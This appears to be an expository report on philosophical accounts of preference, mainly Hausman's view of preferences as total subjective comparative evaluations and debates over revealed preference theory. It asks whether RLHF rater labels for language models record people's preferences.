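# Preferences as all-things-considered evaluations, and whether human feedback data records them

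## What "preference" can mean, and why feedback data raises the question

To prefer one thing to another is, roughly, to rank it higher. Economists use people's preferences to explain what they buy. Decision theorists ask which patterns of preference a rational person could have, and some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Companies that build chatbots now use the word too. They pay people to compare pairs of replies, call the records "preference data", and train their models on these records. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what in a person's mind or conduct the word "preference" refers to, so the same question arises about what preference data records.

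Suppose a rater, a person who compares or scores a model's replies, is told to mark the less harmful of two replies. A user has asked how to open a locked car. Reply A recommends a locksmith, and reply B explains how to force the door with a strip of metal. The rater marks A, though she would rather have had B if the car were her own. On one view, her label (the recorded answer "A is better than B") does not state a preference for A, because she was reporting which reply better meets a standard her employer gave her. On the other view, the label does state a preference, because a preference is just a comparative evaluation and she has made one.

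Developers then use the label in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first round of training, a language model tends to reproduce the patterns of its training text, including harmful speech. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps developers take to change this. First, raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, which can score any possible output on how well it meets the criterion. Fourth, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.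 None of these steps depends on the labels being preferences. If the raters had ranked the replies by length, the same procedure would train the model to give longer or shorter answers. Successful training therefore doesn't establish what the labels record, and Coyne is right to ask the people who design the training exactly what they are asking raters to do.

### Four everyday meanings

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the opening chapter of his book on the concept, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2012) finds four main things that people mean when they talk about preferences in ordinary English. He notes that people often talk about preferences without using the word, as when a waiter asks "Which would you like?"

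People sometimes use "prefer" to compare enjoyment. To say that Hausman's dog Itzhak prefers ground beef to dry dog food is only to say that Itzhak enjoys the beef more. The comparison can be of enjoyment overall or in some particular respect.

When Margaret Thatcher said she preferred one policy to another, she was telling her audience that she judged it superior, not that she enjoyed it more. Hausman calls this a comparative evaluation, in which the agent judges x to be better than y in some regard. The evaluation is partial if it ranks the alternatives by one criterion and total if it ranks them by every consideration the agent judges relevant. Thatcher might have objected to government health care on ideological grounds while favouring a stronger National Health Service on political ones. These two partial evaluations conflict. To reach a total evaluation, she would have had to decide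 how to weigh the two considerations against each other, which is harder than noticing what one enjoys and leaves more room for mistakes.

A third meaning of "preference" is favouring, as when people say that affirmative action involves racial preferences. The policy gives members of some groups a better chance of a job or a university place, but the officials who run it need not like those applicants better or think them superior.

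Finally, "preference" can mean a choice ranking. A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad wants to know which to bring. In this sense, Jill prefers soup to salad if and only if she chooses soup when she knows she faces a choice between the two.

Whether the rater's label records a preference depends on which meaning is used. She may well have enjoyed reading B more, so her label is a poor guide to enjoyment. It does express a comparative evaluation, but a partial one, because her instructions told her to judge only harm. Favouring describes the developers better than it describes her, because by training on her label they make replies like A more likely to appear, whether or not anybody likes them. Choice ranking is harder to apply, because she chose which reply to mark but was never offered a choice of which to receive. If she had been, she would have taken B.

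Other authors count the meanings differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists comparative evaluation, favouring and choice ranking, but has no separate entry for enjoyment. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of Hausman's book, Decancq recalls that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen named two central meanings, a ranking by the agent's own expected advantage and a representation of her choices. Hausman's list does not include advantage. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo also defends two senses and blames a long deadlock in welfare economics on economists' failure to tell them apart. We can see the difficulty with feedback data without settling the number. Calling a label a preference does not specify which of these meanings applies, and the inference from "she preferred A" to "she wanted A" or "A would suit her" holds only in some senses.

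In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) restates his view that a preference in economics is a ranking by everything the agent regards as relevant to choice, including her moral commitments. The reach of this concept is in question. It is broad only in that it allows any kind of consideration. The ranking must still take into account all the considerations that move the agent, so a ranking by harm alone does not obviously qualify.

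### What makes a ranking a preference ordering

Economists and decision theorists usually start from a relation between alternatives and impose conditions on it, rather than starting from everyday meanings. The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y if she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. This relation determines the other two. She strictly prefers x to y if she weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other.

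Two conditions do most of the work.

- **Completeness:** for any two alternatives x and y, the agent weakly prefers x to y or weakly prefers y to x.
- **Transitivity:** for any three alternatives x, y and z, if she weakly prefers x to y and y to z, then she weakly prefers x to z.

If both hold over a finite set of alternatives, the agent can rank them from worst to best, with ties allowed. An ordinal utility function assigns numbers to the alternatives so that x gets at least as high a number as y exactly when the agent weakly prefers x to y. For finite sets, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this result with three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Both rows of numbers below represent her ranking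 equally well.

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function u | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Utility function v | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The numbers represent only the order of the traveller's preferences. The second row doesn't show that Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff for her. Averaging the numbers would also be a mistake. A coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff averages 2 under u, the same as Bangkok, and 5 under v, far below Bangkok, although she ranks the three cities the same way in both. To say anything about the gaps between destinations, a theorist needs more information, such as how she ranks lotteries over them. As Hausman explains, when economists say that an agent maximizes utility, they mean only that she goes as far up her preference ranking as she thinks she can, not that utility is a good she pursues.

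Real people satisfy the two conditions imperfectly. It is doubtful, for example, that anyone must be able to rank a world in which two more people learn to read against one in which two more people reach the age of sixty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A standard counterexample to transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened first cup to the syrupy last one. Many theorists treat the conditions as demands of rationality or as useful idealizations, and Hausman adds that incomplete preferences are still preferences.

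The formal theory of preference assumes little about what a ranking is based on. If a rater ranks replies completely and transitively, a utility function can represent the ranking, whether the rater ranked them by enjoyment, total merit, harmfulness or word count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians have often used the logic of preference to represent objective betterness, without reference to any agent's attitudes. So fitting numbers to labels cannot show that the labels express preferences in any of the everyday senses.

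Reward models also take a step beyond ordinal utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, multiplied by a parameter for how reliably she picks the better option. With that parameter set at 1, and r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies, the assumption gives

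P(rater marks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Scores of 2 and 1 predict that raters will mark A about 73 per cent of the time, and scores of 5 and 1 predict about 98 per cent. The order is the same in both cases but the predictions differ, so the size of the gap matters here, as it did not for the traveller. It reflects how consistently raters mark one reply over the other. A developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether a wide gap means that everyone much prefers A, or that the instructions were clear and A was plainly the less harmful reply, though nobody cared very much.

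### The preferentist reading

Many researchers nonetheless describe the procedure in terms of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize this habit. They quote the 2022 paper in which Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 and claimed to have aligned it to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people". The critics object that raters in such projects answer questions about helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so the labels record judgments of how good a reply is as an example of its kind.

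This report uses the term "preferentist reading" for the disputed claim that labels record people's preferences and that training on them fits a model to those preferences. The second part of the claim depends on the first, but the first is not enough to establish it, because developers usually pool labels from many raters, and the pooled ranking may not match any single rater's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" more broadly, for a cluster of four theses. Two concern agents in general: people approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and being rational means maximizing expected utility. The other two are that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy the aggregate of everyone's preferences. One could reject all four and still accept the preferentist reading. For instance, a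 developer might think that labels record preferences and that an assistant should often override those preferences.

The critics took the word "preferentism" from the philosophy of welfare and cite a 2011 work by the philosopher H. E. Baber. Baber's encyclopedia entry *Preference-Satisfaction* (2011) treats preferentism as another name for the desire theory of well-being. The theory's rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure has intrinsic value, and objective list theories, on which several things are good whether or not anyone wants them. Some authors write "preferentialism" instead. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, use that form for a more ambitious doctrine that explains both rationality and morality by preferences alone. They believe that morality is essentially about welfare, and welfare about preferences.

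Although they share a name, a theory of what makes lives go well and a theory of what a label records are different, and one could be true without the other. Nobody supposes, for example, that the rater is better off when a stranger's chatbot recommends a locksmith. Still, the welfare literature gives the preferentist reading of labels some support. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that poor women in the Global South who do not desire better conditions nevertheless prefer them. If that is right, a person can prefer something without desiring it, so the rater's indifference to reply A leaves open whether she prefers it. But her case differs from that of Baber's women, who would be better off with what they rank higher. The rater ranked A higher only on a scale that her employer chose, and by her own standards she would rather have B.

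A defender of the preferentist reading therefore needs a concept of preference that includes judgments made by a standard. Hausman's concept, which includes moral judgments and anything else the agent considers relevant to choice, is the most carefully worked out candidate. Does it make the preferentist reading true? If it does, how much can we learn about a rater from calling her judgments "preferences", when the term covers what she wants, what she thinks is right and what she was instructed to look for?

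## Hausman's account: a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation

Hausman starts from the conditions that economists impose on preferences and the way they use preferences to explain and predict what people do. He then asks what a preference would have to be for those conditions to be even roughly true of it. In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, he answers that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation, meaning the agent's own ranking of alternatives by everything she considers relevant. In a 2023 article replying to critics, he kept this definition but granted that some of his earlier wording had invited misunderstanding.

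### Five axioms

Textbooks usually state completeness and transitivity as axioms and leave other assumptions about preference unstated. Hausman finds three more axioms in economic practice, for a total of five.

- **Context independence.** The agent's preference between x and y stays the same from one context to another, whatever else is on offer.
- **Stability.** Her preferences stay largely the same over the period in which economists are trying to explain or predict her choices.
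- **Choice determination.** If she knows which alternatives she can choose, she never chooses one while preferring another, and if she knows of one that she prefers to all the others, she chooses it.

Economists concede that all five have exceptions. For example, people's preferences can change quickly in unsettled times, and people often settle for an option that is good enough when a better one is available. In some cases the exaggeration does little harm. A car buyer who has made a short list based on price and reliability can probably rank the cars on it. Her ranking may hold steady until she buys, and she will then buy the highest-ranked car she can get.

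The axioms describe a model of choice and do not define preference, but they narrow down what a preference could be. It has to be the kind of thing that could satisfy them, which rules out an itch, for example, because an itch could not be transitive.

Completeness requires preferences to be comparative. A diner can want both the soup and the salad, but she cannot prefer both, because to prefer something is to prefer it to something else. Completeness also requires far more comparisons than people need to make in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers one to all the rest. She doesn't need to rank the other four.

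Transitivity suggests that a preference is an evaluation that other people can criticize. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the opening chapter of the second edition of *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*, Hausman gives two arguments that a rational person's preferences are transitive. One, from the philosopher John Broome, is that if preferring x to y involves judging x better than y, transitivity follows from the logic of "better than", as it does for "taller than". The other is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and owns z. She should be willing to pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. She then owns z again and is three fees poorer. Experimenters can probably find intransitive preferences in everybody, but Hausman compares these to mistakes in arithmetic, which do not show that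 the rules of arithmetic are wrong.

We learn less from the stability axiom. It fits a lasting state of mind better than a passing urge, but changing one's preferences is not irrational, and Hausman treats the axiom mainly as a limit on where economists can apply the theory. Context independence has a strange consequence for what preferences rank, and choice determination does more than the other axioms to settle what goes into them.

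### From choice determination to total evaluation

According to Hausman, the textbook by Mas-Colell and colleagues never states choice determination, and Varian's gives it only as an informal hypothesis about rational consumers. Yet without it, preferences would not explain anything people do. Choice determination implies that preferences motivate. If Jill knows she can have x and prefers it to everything else she can have, she chooses x rather than merely approving of it. It also implies that preferences take into account everything that influences her choice, including her moral commitments.

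1. An agent's preferences, beliefs and constraints together settle what she chooses.
2. Moral commitments, such as a commitment to keeping promises, sometimes affect what people choose.
3. A moral commitment is neither a belief about the alternatives nor a constraint.
4. So moral commitments affect choice through preferences, and a ranking that leaves them out is not yet the agent's preference ranking.

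The third step can be defended even though people say "I can't come, I promised". Lehtinen (2013) explains in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, a review of the book, that Hausman uses "constraint" to mean a fact about what the agent can choose. A woman who has promised to babysit can still choose to go out. Her belief that she made a promise doesn't keep her at home by itself, because someone with the same belief who didn't care about promises would go out anyway.

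In the book's fourth chapter, *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, Hausman concludes that "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices". His argument that moral considerations influence preferences would apply equally well to spite, good taste or loyalty to a football club. Decancq accordingly lists aesthetic considerations, passions and whims alongside moral considerations as influences on preferences in Hausman's view. Amartya Sen rejects Hausman's conclusion because he thinks people who act on a commitment sometimes choose against their preferences.

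The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of the premises, most obviously the claim that preferences, beliefs and constraints determine choice. Hausman defends this claim by appeal to prediction. "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" he asks in a passage that Lehtinen quotes. If some further motive could always intervene, an economist who knew a person's ranking, beliefs and constraints still could not work out what she would do. This gives economists a good reason to want a ranking that determines choice, but it doesn't show that what people ordinarily call their preferences form such a ranking.

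Hausman comes close to admitting this. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* he suggests that we can treat choice determination as a modelling decision. Once "preference" covers everything that influences choice apart from beliefs and constraints, only random errors can violate the axiom. But then the axiom and the definition support each other, and someone who regards preference as one motive among several will reject both. Lehtinen similarly complains that Hausman's reply to Sen persuades only readers who already accept that preferences are total.

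Lehtinen also questions whether a model can represent commitment only through preferences, beliefs and constraints. In game theory, the players' preferences and beliefs do not determine what they do without a solution concept, a rule that picks out which combinations of strategies count as solutions of the game. A theorist could in principle build commitment into that rule rather than into the players' preferences. Lehtinen admits that this would be very hard to formalize, and he agrees with Hausman that the payoffs in a game should include everything that could motivate the players. He objects only to the claim that commitments *must* go into preferences, and that objection seems right.

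### The words of the definition

Hausman uses "evaluation" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the 2023 article, he says that calling preferences evaluations means only that they are rankings that influence choices, wherever the rankings come from. In the preface to the book, he describes preferences as "more like judgments" than desires are, because a person who compares alternatives has to weigh them. A hungry man who grabs the nearest roll has a ranking, and so an evaluation in the weaker sense, but it is less clear that he has judged anything. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner objects to the stronger sense.

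"Comparative" means that a preference ranks one thing against another. "Subjective" means that it ranks the alternatives as the agent understands them. If a vegetarian wrongly thinks the soup contains meat, she is ranking a soup with meat in it below the salad. Her ranking is also a state of mind, so other people have to infer it from what she says and does, using assumptions about what she believes.

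Hausman thinks that people can argue with preferences, although some economists conclude that nobody can because preferences are subjective. In his example, Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream and thinks that only the taste matters. She then reads in a newspaper that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of *E. coli*. The report gives her a reason to change both her ranking and her view of which considerations are relevant to it.

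One of the two opposites of "total" is "partial", as in Thatcher's separate ideological and political rankings of health policy. Hausman later gives the example of Jill, who ranks alternatives both by how much she would enjoy them and, separately, by how much they would benefit her uncle. Either ranking would match her total ranking if nothing else mattered to her, but other things usually do.

A total evaluation also differs from an overall evaluation, which is what people usually mean by a preference in everyday speech. An overall evaluation takes in many considerations but still competes with others, such as duties. Hausman illustrates the difference with Bonnie, who has promised to babysit. Most people would say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed home because of her promise. Hausman thinks economists would say that she preferred to stay home because of her promise.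 The two descriptions differ only in whether the promise competes with her preference or helps to form it.

A similar case with three options shows all three kinds of ranking. Nora has promised to spend the evening with a friend who is recovering from an operation. She could also go to the theatre, or stay home and watch television. She finds sickrooms depressing, so she would enjoy the visit least. But she is fond of her friend and curious to hear how he is doing, so she likes the idea of the visit better than watching television, though not as much as going to the theatre. She also takes her promise seriously.

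| | By enjoyment (partial) | By overall liking (overall) | By everything that moves her (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Theatre | Theatre | Visit |
| Second | Television | Visit | Theatre |
| Third | Visit | Television | Television |

Nora visits her friend in hospital instead of going to the theatre. In everyday English she would have preferred the theatre, but in Hausman's sense she preferred the visit. If the hospital had been closed to visitors, that constraint would have led her to go to the theatre without changing her preferences. A false belief that it was closed would have had the same effect.

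Other considerations can outweigh the promise. If it had been the play's last night, Nora might have gone to see it and felt guilty. The theatre would then have been first in her total ranking, even though the promise counted against it. Preferences that take in moral considerations are not necessarily moral, because those considerations have only the weight that the person choosing gives them, which may be very little.

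### Everything she considered, or everything she should have

Lehtinen describes the option at the top of a total ranking as the one the agent most prefers "all things considered". This phrase can refer to everything the agent considered or to everything she ought to have considered. A doctor who says that, all things considered, a patient should have the operation usually means the second, since she would withdraw the remark if she found she had overlooked an allergy.

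Hausman's total ranking reflects what the agent did consider. The definition in his opening chapter leaves it to the agent to judge what is relevant, and he adds elsewhere that he assumes nothing about what she will count as relevant or whether she is well informed. Jill's total ranking might be the result of long thought, or parts of it might rest on a whim. She might not know important facts, or might have thought carelessly about the ones she does know. She might abandon the ranking as soon as she reflected on it. It would still be total, because "total" contrasts with "partial" and does not require careful thought.

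His wording elsewhere is less clear. The abstract of *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011) defines preferences as comparative evaluations with respect to "everything relevant to value or choice", without specifying who decides what is relevant. But the axiom of choice determination implies that preferences reflect only what the agent considered. Suppose Nora has forgotten her promise and goes to the theatre. If her preferences reflected everything she ought to have considered, she would have preferred to visit her friend. She knew she could and nothing prevented her, so her preferences would have failed to determine her choice. If her preferences reflect only what she did consider, she preferred the theatre and chose it, as the axiom requires.

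What an agent judges relevant can also differ from what moves her. A shopper may choose a jam because it is at eye level and sincerely deny that its position influenced her. If her preferences reflect only what she judges relevant, then the position influenced her choice without influencing her preferences, and choice determination fails again. Hausman does not always separate these two ideas. He speaks of what the agent judges relevant, but he also says that whatever influences choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing preferences.

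Hausman's treatment of psychological experiments suggests that he needs the second formulation. Psychologists have found that describing the same options differently can change what people choose. Decancq reports that Hausman would treat such context effects as influences on preferences, rather than add context to the model as a separate cause of choice. On this view, the jam's position affects the shopper's ranking even though it isn't one of her reasons. The definition then covers more than "considerations" in the ordinary sense, and "evaluation" seems a loose word for some of it.

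### Whole states of the world

Someone may prefer bread to cereal for breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. If the alternatives are simply bread and cereal, her preference depends on whether there is butter, which violates context independence. An economist can avoid this by treating bread when there is butter and bread when there is none as different alternatives.

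But butter isn't the only thing that could matter. Hausman imagines Jack deciding between one scoop of ice cream and two. Which he prefers depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, has an upset stomach, or is on a diet, and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. Strictly speaking, then, Jack has no preference between one scoop and two. He can, however, rank two complete states of the world that differ only in how many scoops he eats. Saying that someone prefers beer to coffee is also shorthand, since few people who want a beer after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon would also want one at breakfast.

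Hausman calls this an idealization. To rank complete states of the world, people would need extraordinarily complete knowledge, and since they are usually unsure what their actions will lead to, the alternatives are even more complicated than Jack's case suggests. A person's gut feelings could in principle rank everything consistently, but Hausman thinks it more plausible that anyone with such a ranking would have had to weigh many competing considerations. Because this would take superhuman powers of evaluation, he infers that real people do not have complete and transitive preferences.

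In practice, economists need to describe the alternatives only as finely as the problem requires. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of drinking coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next morning because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Distinguishing mornings with an important meeting from mornings without one may be enough to predict what she will drink. The prediction could still be wrong, for instance if she has a sore throat and wants tea on a morning without an important meeting.

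Thoma thinks the mismatch is more serious than Hausman allows. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she argues that explanations of choice will often involve partial evaluations, whose objects are coarser than those of the preferences decision theorists ascribe to people. On this view, she drinks coffee in the morning because she likes how it tastes, and she need not have ranked two complete worlds. Hausman can reply that ignoring other differences between the worlds is harmless when they don't affect her choice. This reply justifies using the model for prediction, but it does less to show that she has a total ranking in her mind in addition to her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm.

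Describing alternatives in fine detail can also make the axioms too easy to satisfy. Suppose that Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, in violation of transitivity. A defender of the axioms could split x into two alternatives: x₁, which is x when the other option is y, and x₂, which is x when the other option is z. Jack then prefers x₁ to y, y to z, and z to x₂, which is not a cycle. Any cycle could be explained away like this. Broome avoids the problem by treating outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. But to apply this rule, an economist needs a view about which differences it is rational to care about, and economists usually present the axioms as formal conditions that assume no such view.

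### A modelling choice

In the 2023 article, Hausman presents the total concept as economists' choice about how to model people, not a discovery about how the mind works, and says no experiment could refute it. He says economists may give an everyday word a new meaning as long as the definition they state matches the way they use the word. In his view, revealed preference theory, which equates preferring with choosing, fails this test.

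There is some independent evidence that the total concept passes. Lehtinen points out that several game theorists, including Ariel Rubinstein and Ken Binmore, had already argued that the payoffs in a game should include every consideration that affects the players' choices. Lehtinen also lists four reasons that the 2012 book gives for using a single, total concept of preference. It fits economic practice, it separates what preferences are from what they depend on, it roughly matches everyday usage, and game theory and expected utility theory need it to predict and explain. He gives most weight to the last. The appeal to everyday usage is the weakest. Hausman wrote in 2023 that the total concept conflicts with how most people outside economics think about choice, and Bonnie's case supports this.

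The model is convenient for prediction because it leaves out people's reasons for their preferences. A theatre manager predicting ticket sales at a given price does not need to know who stays away out of boredom and who stays away because of a promise. The difference will matter if she adds a second performance, since people in Nora's position might come to that one and the bored would not. Hausman therefore wants economists to study how people form their final preferences, his term for preferences among the actions open to them. These depend on what people believe the actions will lead to and on how they rank the consequences. He thinks explanations by preference would be trivial without some account of this kind.

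Hausman considers the total concept a very poor choice for understanding how people make up their minds. While Nora is still deciding, she asks herself whether her friend is counting on her and whether she could visit tomorrow instead. Asking which evening she prefers in the total sense would not help her, because she won't have an answer until she has finished deliberating. She needs a way to talk about the considerations separately, and the everyday contrast between what she would like and what she promised gives her one.

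The concept is also ill-suited to weakness of will. Suppose Nora concludes that she ought to visit her friend but goes to the theatre instead. In Hausman's sense she preferred the theatre, but Nora would say that she failed to do what she thought best. A single ranking that always matches her choice cannot represent this conflict. According to Lehtinen, Hausman accepts that economists cannot use the concept to discuss weakness of will or self-governance, but thinks they are justified in using it for their own purposes. Lehtinen finds this proposal hard to evaluate because nobody can tell in advance whether a particular choice is close enough to a typical economic problem for the concept to apply.

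## Whether a preference is simply a choice

Hausman's total ranking is a state of mind, so other people have to infer it. Revealed preference theory makes that inference unnecessary by holding that to prefer x to y is to choose x over y, or to be disposed to. On this view, an economist who has recorded the choice has recorded the preference. If the theory is right, the preferentist reading of feedback data is easy to defend, because a label is a recorded choice and there is nothing further in the rater's mind that it could fail to match.

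The economist Paul Samuelson set out the theory in 1938. Earlier economists had explained what people buy by the pleasure they expect from it, which they called utility but could not measure accurately. By the 1930s leading economists had stopped relying on amounts of pleasure and used only the order in which a buyer ranks the options, but they still thought of that ranking as something in the buyer's mind. Samuelson, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference by choice.

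The methods that grew out of his proposal rest on an inference that *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) states at the start. If a shopper who maximizes utility buys one bundle of goods when another is cheaper, she prefers the bundle she bought. Suppose bundle x is four loaves and two bags of apples, and bundle y is two loaves and four bags of apples.

| | Cost of x | Cost of y |
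|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (loaf £2, apples £1) | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 (loaf £1, apples £2) | £8 | £10 |

If she buys x in the first week, she shows that she prefers it to y, which would have left her £2 to spend on something else. If she then buys y in the second week, she shows that she prefers y to x. No utility function can give each bundle a higher number than the other, so either she is inconsistent or her tastes have changed, and the economist can tell this from her purchases alone. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such pairs of choices by requiring that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available.

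In 1950 Houthakker showed that conditions on choice could reproduce everything that ordinal utility theory implies about consumer demand. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices, and economists now use such functions to predict what people will choose in situations not yet observed. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts this history and distinguishes these methods from the claim that preferences, in economics, are nothing more than patterns in choice. The philosophical dispute is about that claim, which is itself limited to economics. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean, like everyone else, to describe her state of mind.

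### Actual and hypothetical choices

The theory that a preference is simply a choice is unlikely to work if it counts only choices people have actually made. Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, he does not prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when he could have had toast, he prefers toast to bran flakes and also bran flakes to toast. We cannot infer anything about his tastes from the fact that he never faced the choice.

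Defenders therefore usually include choices that people would make. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, imagines that Eve might face any of four menus: lobster and steak, steak and salad, lobster and salad, or all three. If she would choose lobster whenever it is on the menu and steak when it is not, her choices rank all three dishes, even if she never faces some of the menus. On his definition, Eve weakly prefers one dish to another if she would choose it in at least one realistic situation in which she could have had the other.

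### The two pizzerias

The best-known objection to the theory is that choices also depend on beliefs. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives an example with two diners, Tony and Vincent, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but wrongly believes it is closed.

1. Tony and Vincent make the same choice in the same circumstances.
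2. They have opposite preferences between the two restaurants.
3. If preferring one restaurant to another were just choosing it, they would have the same preference.
4. So preferring is not just choosing.

The difference matters for prediction. If someone tells the two men that Pizza Vesuvio is open, Tony will turn round and Vincent will not. Beck borrows another case from Thoma, in which Sam mistakes wasabi paste for avocado and eats a spoonful. An economist who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be wrong about what she will do next time.

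Including hypothetical choices helps only if the theory says which hypothetical choices count. Tony would choose Pizza Vesuvio if he *knew* it was open. If the only condition is that it is open, he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli, as he did tonight. So the definition gives the right answer about Tony only when it mentions his beliefs, which are among the states of mind the theory was meant to eliminate.

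### Outcomes that nobody gets to choose

Hausman's other main objection is that game theory requires preferences among outcomes that a player will never choose between. Suppose Ann decides whether she and Ben spend Saturday at the seaside or in the city, and Ben then decides what they do there.

| | Seaside: sailing | Seaside: swimming | City: concert | City: museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ranking | First | Fourth | Second | Third |
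| Ben's ranking | Second | First | Third | Fourth |

Hausman argues that if people had preferences only among the things they can choose, economists could not even define the following game. Ann chooses between the city and the seaside, and Ben then chooses the activity. Ann would most like to go sailing, but she expects that Ben would choose swimming, so she picks the city, and Ben picks the concert. To describe this game, an economist has to say how Ann ranks sailing against swimming, although that choice would have been Ben's. The economist also has to say how Ben ranks them, because his liking for swimming kept Ann away from the seaside, even though her decision means that he never chooses between the two.

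A defender can again appeal to hypothetical choices by asking what Ann would do if the activity were up to her. Clarke's definition requires that any combination of outcomes could form a menu. He claims, against Hausman, that the overwhelming majority of current economic models meet this requirement. In the Saturday game, it seems harmless to imagine Ann choosing between sailing and swimming.

Equating preference with choice is less harmless when people care about how an outcome comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were an orange as well. Erna might be delighted if her host insisted on giving her the last apple. She can rank that outcome but cannot choose it, because then it would no longer be her host's doing. So the appeal to hypothetical choices answers the objection for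 many games, but not for those in which the players care who made the decision.

### Thoma's defence

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes to the first objection that economists need to take account of beliefs, but argues that they need to do so only when they describe the options. They can still hold that a preference is a choice between options as the agent sees them. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions on these descriptions.

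- They should be consistent with what the agent believes about the nature and consequences of her possible actions.
- They should include any feature she perceives that makes a difference to what she would choose.

Tony, then, chose Pizza Bella Napoli over the other options he thought he had. As far as he knew, Pizza Vesuvio was not one of them, so he did not choose Pizza Bella Napoli over it. Similarly, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado. Described this way, neither choice supports the wrong prediction. Thoma thinks the concession is small, because we learn from an agent's beliefs how she sees her options, but not what motivates her to choose one of them.

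Hausman finds it awkward that, on Thoma's version of the theory, Vincent and Tony made different choices. Both chose to eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, but Vincent could have eaten at Pizza Vesuvio and Tony thought he could not. Someone watching them would see no difference. One attraction of the theory was that choices can be observed, but now an observer cannot tell what somebody chose without knowing what he believed. Hausman adds that we work out people's beliefs partly from what they do, given what they want, so we rely on preferences as states of mind after all. He acknowledges that Thoma can answer that economists don't need a theory of how anyone finds out what people believe.

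Beck objects to the second condition. If a description should mention the caffeine in a drink but not the colour of the cup, the obvious reason is that the agent cares about the caffeine, and in that case Thoma is using information about motives under another name. This conclusion seems hasty, because an economist can discover, without knowing why, that someone's choices change with the caffeine content and not with the colour of the cup. Still, Beck is right that an economist who follows Thoma's advice will collect much the same information as one who asks what the agent's preferences are sensitive to.

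In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma defends treating preferences as patterns of choice rather than mental states. Her reason is that economists gain by treating the causes of choice as a black box, not the old behaviourist suspicion of anything unobservable. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, one theory covers all these cases, so long as the choices are consistent.

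Hausman replies that total evaluations already leave out most of the psychology. He also doubts that economists can predict much from past choices alone. Someone's vote between candidates P and Q helps to predict her vote between R and S only as evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities. She cares about who wins, which no single voter chooses.

### Why coffee or tea is too coarse

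Thoma's most original argument is about what preferences rank. She again uses the example of drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, before an important meeting. Suppose her flatmate tries to represent these choices with a preference ordering. If he describes the options only as "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", her choices are inconsistent unless she is indifferent. But he knows she is not indifferent, because on each day she would have looked for the drink she wanted, and chosen it, even if he had misplaced it.

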